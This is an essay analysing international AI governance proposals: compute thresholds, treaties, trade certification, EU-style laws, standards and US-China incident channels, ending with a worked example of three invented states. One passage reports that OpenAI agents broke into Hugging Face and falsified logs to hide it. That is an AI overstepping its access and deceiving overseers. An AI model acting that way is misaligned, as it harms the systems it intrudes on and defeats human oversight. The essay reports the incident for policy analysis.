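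The computing-power threshold determines which models anyone examines. The proposals in the review set it from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same abilities, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Some researchers want to revise it every couple of months. Treaty members who prefer to act by consensus would struggle to keep up, and Scholefield and colleagues sensibly leave the revisions to the institutes.

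The treaty assumes that the institutes can recognise an unacceptable risk, although Britain's has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also assumes that they are free to report unfavourable findings. For security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's companies, and each government would have to trust the other's verdict. A government would also have to halt its leading company on its own officials' advice.

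The review mentions regional institutes for states that cannot afford their own. This helps states that are unable to comply, but the treaty does less about unwilling ones. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives to join, but the treaty's listed provisions include neither of these, nor any measure against states that stay out. If China joined and the United States did not, China's only response under the treaty would be to leave.

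### Certifying states and restricting trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, centre their proposal on trade. A new International AI Organization would audit states, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities, and certify those that adopt minimum rules and can enforce them. Members would ban products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a state could fail the audit because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them. An honest audit would therefore identify states that adopt the rules but do not enforce them.

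A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them. This would cost less than setting up its own inspectorate, and buyers might trust the results more.

Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a state to ban trade with uncertified states to keep its own certificate. Members of a treaty usually each hope that someone else will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and members would have to act together to prevent it. If a few large markets left, however, others might follow, because staying would mean cutting off trade with those markets.

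Members' threat to stop buying AI products from states that stay out works best on small states, but the most dangerous models are likely to come from large ones. Suppose that meeting the standard costs a state's AI industry 5 percent of its sales. A small state sells 60 percent of its AI products to members, and there is an even chance that they would stop buying. It expects to lose 30 percent of its sales by staying out, so it joins. A large state sells 30 percent of its AI products to members, but members rely on its models, so there is only a 10 percent chance that they would stop. It expects to lose 3 percent of its sales by staying out, which is less than it would lose by meeting the standard, so it stays out.

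Frontier states would also face the least international inspection. Trager and colleagues worry that foreign inspectors would learn how to build the most advanced models, so they leave oversight of frontier companies to the companies' own governments. In 2023 they thought it reasonable to expect the United States and China to develop highly capable regulators. Three years later, the White House accord still relies on companies to choose their own auditors.

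Other drafts are harsher on states that stay out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and asset restrictions against states that try to develop it and, if these fail, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny non-members the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence.

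The draft's notes compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Four exceptions may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but one would be too many if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so these drafts are consistent in considering force. However, attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. A threat of force is therefore more believable against weaker states, as is a threat to stop trade.

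| Proposal | What it relies on | What happens to states that stay out |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Independent regulators in every member state | The plan considers defection only in its second phase |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Candid testers, and governments that will pause their own companies | No listed measure |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Capable regulators in frontier states, and customs officers who can trace AI in products | They lose trade and perhaps chips |
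| Ban on superintelligence (MIRI) | Members who can find hidden projects and will act against them | Sanctions, then possibly force |

### Laws modelled on the EU's

Many states have borrowed ideas from the EU's AI Act rather than wait for a treaty. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" AI, much as the EU does on high-risk systems. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The delay gives Korean companies time to learn the rules, but when it ends, a large company may still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply.

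Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. Hospitals may need the extra time, but mistakes there can do the most harm. It would be safer to require hospitals to report serious incidents immediately and to allow the longer delay only for paperwork.

Both laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Schwab and colleagues looked more broadly at what governments without frontier developers have put in place, examining individual provisions in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of four subjects (risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting). But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

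This looks like the isomorphic mimicry that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock described, but a government may also have good reason to try voluntary guidance before it writes a law, or may know that it could not force a foreign developer to obey. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and their experience will show whether a state without a frontier developer can enforce them. The duties will have force if regulators can block a model that breaks the rules or get its developer to change it, but not if developers only send documents that nobody has time to read.

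In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. The duties would begin a set time after the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027). This is a sensible way to delay the duties, since it ties them to the missing standards and still sets a final date.

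It also shows that a rich jurisdiction with experienced regulators can lack an institution that its own law depends on. A country that copied the Act's duties and dates would have the same gap and less influence over the European committees that were supposed to fill it. It could avoid this by starting with duties that need no new technical standard, such as reporting incidents.

### Whether developers will move to lax states

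In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. If safety tests are a burden in one country, a developer may move its work to another. Governments may then weaken their rules to attract developers. Marwala adds that rules that differ between countries favour large companies, which can afford lawyers for each one.

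The article gives no example of a developer that moved to escape a safety rule. Moving is hard for a frontier developer, which needs specialised staff, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips. It may also be pointless, because a law can cover any company that sells its model in the jurisdiction, wherever the company is based, as the EU's does.

A company can also take advantage of lax rules without moving. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere, but give European customers thorough risk assessments and other customers only the minimum. Europe's data protection law spread more easily because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different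 model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Each is probably right about different duties. A company can withhold a document from the rest of the world at no cost. But suppose a duty requires a safeguard inside the model. If the safeguard loses the company $10 million a year in sales outside Europe, and maintaining a second model without it would cost $30 million, the company will keep the safeguard everywhere. If the safeguard loses it $100 million, it will make the second model. States that mainly use AI therefore gain most from foreign rules that change the model cheaply, and should write their own rules where companies supply only documents.

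### Who writes the technical standards

Marwala suggests that national laws refer to international technical standards, so that countries with few experts do not have to write their own. He also wants states to recognise one another's certificates, and developers to keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained and tested a model. This would save small regulators a lot of work. But a standard contains choices about which dangers to test for, which languages to test in, and how much risk to accept. If only a few countries and companies make these choices, they may neglect what matters elsewhere.

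Participation in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was unequal. Eleven states from outside the Council joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the others were rich, according to Schwab and colleagues. No African state took part, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

The case for having a small group write the standards is that its members know more and work faster. Scholefield and colleagues cite Kristina Fort's view that safety institutes could write standards more quickly than the international standards bodies, though other states might consider them less legitimate. Trager and colleagues note that some useful standards require secret knowledge of the newest models. A frontier state could recommend a standard without revealing its reasons, but other states would be less likely to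 follow it.

The institutes with access to the models could write the test methods, while all the states affected by the results could decide how much risk is acceptable and how long poorer members may take to comply. A regulator with few staff should try each method before it is adopted, since an office of ten cannot run a test that needs 50 specialists.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had held no official talks on the subject for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). After the two presidents met, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting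 AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

The US and Chinese governments had not publicly defined an incident or said who would answer at each end of their planned AI incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which previewed the presidents' next meeting on 18 and 19 November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on to each other.

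A company also has to notice the incident. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Suppose a company notices 70 percent of serious incidents and reports 90 percent of those, and its government passes on 80 percent of the reports. The other government then learns of only about half of the serious incidents (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). The channel is still worth having, because each warning helps even if others never arrive. It depends less on full compliance by states than the other arrangements now under discussion. It becomes dangerous only if officials treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing has happened, or that an intrusion was a deliberate attack.

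In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI. The panel needs information to publish its assessments, though it doesn't need states to obey it. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that companies' control of data on their models' capabilities is one of the main obstacles to global coordination. The panel will therefore learn least about unreleased models unless companies or their governments cooperate.

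On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, with disclosure of risks and incidents and independent checks. The proposal depends on a good deal of compliance, since governments would have to let others check their companies. It is too early to know what would happen if they refused.

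In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi thinks governments have issued too many declarations without the means to enforce them. He also thinks each new one carries less weight, and that people at risk may believe they are protected when they aren't. He offers four signs that a declaration is a step towards binding law: an end date or review, a timetable for a binding agreement, specific tasks for named parties, and required monitoring or reports. He finds that the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi mostly fall short. Negotiators could use his list while drafting the Manchester Compact.

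Schwab and colleagues also cite a more hopeful view, that voluntary commitments can gradually turn into shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. Researchers could check this by comparing whether governments that signed earlier declarations have since passed more binding duties than similar governments that did not sign.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that any broad treaty can come before a crisis. The United States sees little need for one, a Chinese proposal would make American officials suspicious, and middle powers have little leverage. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for, so a consumer protection deal may collapse once ministers see AI as a security matter. Leicht recommends preparing narrow measures that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis. The incident channel is the kind of narrow deal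 he expects, but the presidents agreed to the wider dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that governments can take small steps before a disaster.

### A decision for three invented states

Suppose three states want a common standard. Arden is rich and has two frontier developers. Its regulator is skilled, but the president can dismiss the director at any time. Belmar is also rich and has six data centres with 200,000 advanced chips, but only five inspectors. Arden's developers rent 40 percent of their computing power in Belmar. Corvia is poor and develops no AI. Its hospitals and welfare offices use 120 imported AI systems, and its regulator has a staff of ten.

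Arden should not be allowed to delay precautions that protect people elsewhere. It can afford them, and one escaped model could harm all three states, just as the fifth laboratory's virus could. From the start, its developers must contain their models during training, protect the weights and report incidents. The three states can't make Arden's regulator independent immediately, so they set up a joint team of evaluators. The developers pay into a fund, which assigns and pays the evaluators. To protect Arden's secrets, the team runs its tests on the developers' premises and reports the results, but not how the developers trained the model.

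Belmar has the money but lacks inspectors. Its data centres must immediately register their chips, identify large customers and report each customer's total use. Foreign inspectors lead the checks in the first year while Belmar trains its own. If the inspections cost $6 million a year, a $30 fee per chip covers them. An advanced chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the fee should not drive customers away.

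Corvia needs a smaller task than full review. Fully reviewing one AI system takes 30 working days, so reviewing all 120 would take 3,600. Ten people each working 180 days a year would need two years, and new systems would arrive in the meantime. If they rely on the joint team's tests of the underlying models, they only need to check how each system works in Corvia's languages and hospitals. At ten days per system, that takes eight months. Hospitals start reporting serious incidents immediately, since that requires little more than a form and someone to read it.

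| | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Containment, security, incident reports and outside tests | Chip register, customer checks and reports of total use | Incident reports, and only tested models in hospitals and welfare offices |
| In stages | Its own regulator takes over routine tests | Its own inspectors take over | Local checks, first in hospitals and welfare offices, then in banks and schools |
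| Who pays | The developers | Data-centre owners, through the fee | Corvia pays its staff, and the developers' fund pays for training |
| Checks | The joint team repeats a fifth of the regulator's tests without warning | Two teams count chips and customers separately | Outside reviewers repeat a tenth of the local checks |
| Trigger for the next stage | A law gives the director a fixed term, and repeated tests agree for two successive models | Separate counts differ by less than 2 percent for a year | No review is more than three months late, and repeated checks agree |

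Corvia must reach its last stage within four years, and only a unanimous vote can extend that deadline. If the fund pays late, the deadline for local checks is extended by the length of the delay, but the duty to report incidents stays in force. Regardless of these dates, if the joint team finds that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, Arden's developers must add stronger safeguards before training continues, and Corvia's offices may not use the model until those safeguards are in place.

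Arden might stop cooperating when a test threatens its leading company. Belmar therefore rents out chips for training only while the joint team's report is current. If Arden shuts the team out, its developers lose 40 percent of their computing power without a new decision by Belmar, which is the advantage of automatic enforcement that Trager and colleagues describe. Belmar would lose the rent and might want to make an exception, so any exception also needs Corvia's consent. The threat weakens as Arden builds more data centres at home. If that would take three years, the three states have about that long to get a fixed term for Arden's director or bring in other states that supply Arden's developers.

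If Arden refuses to sign, Belmar and Corvia should go ahead without it. Belmar can register its chips and identify its customers, and Corvia can check the systems in its hospitals. Neither state can make Arden's unreleased models safe. Belmar could require outside tests before it rents chips to Arden's developers, but first it should find out whether those developers would accept the tests or rent the same chips from a less careful state.
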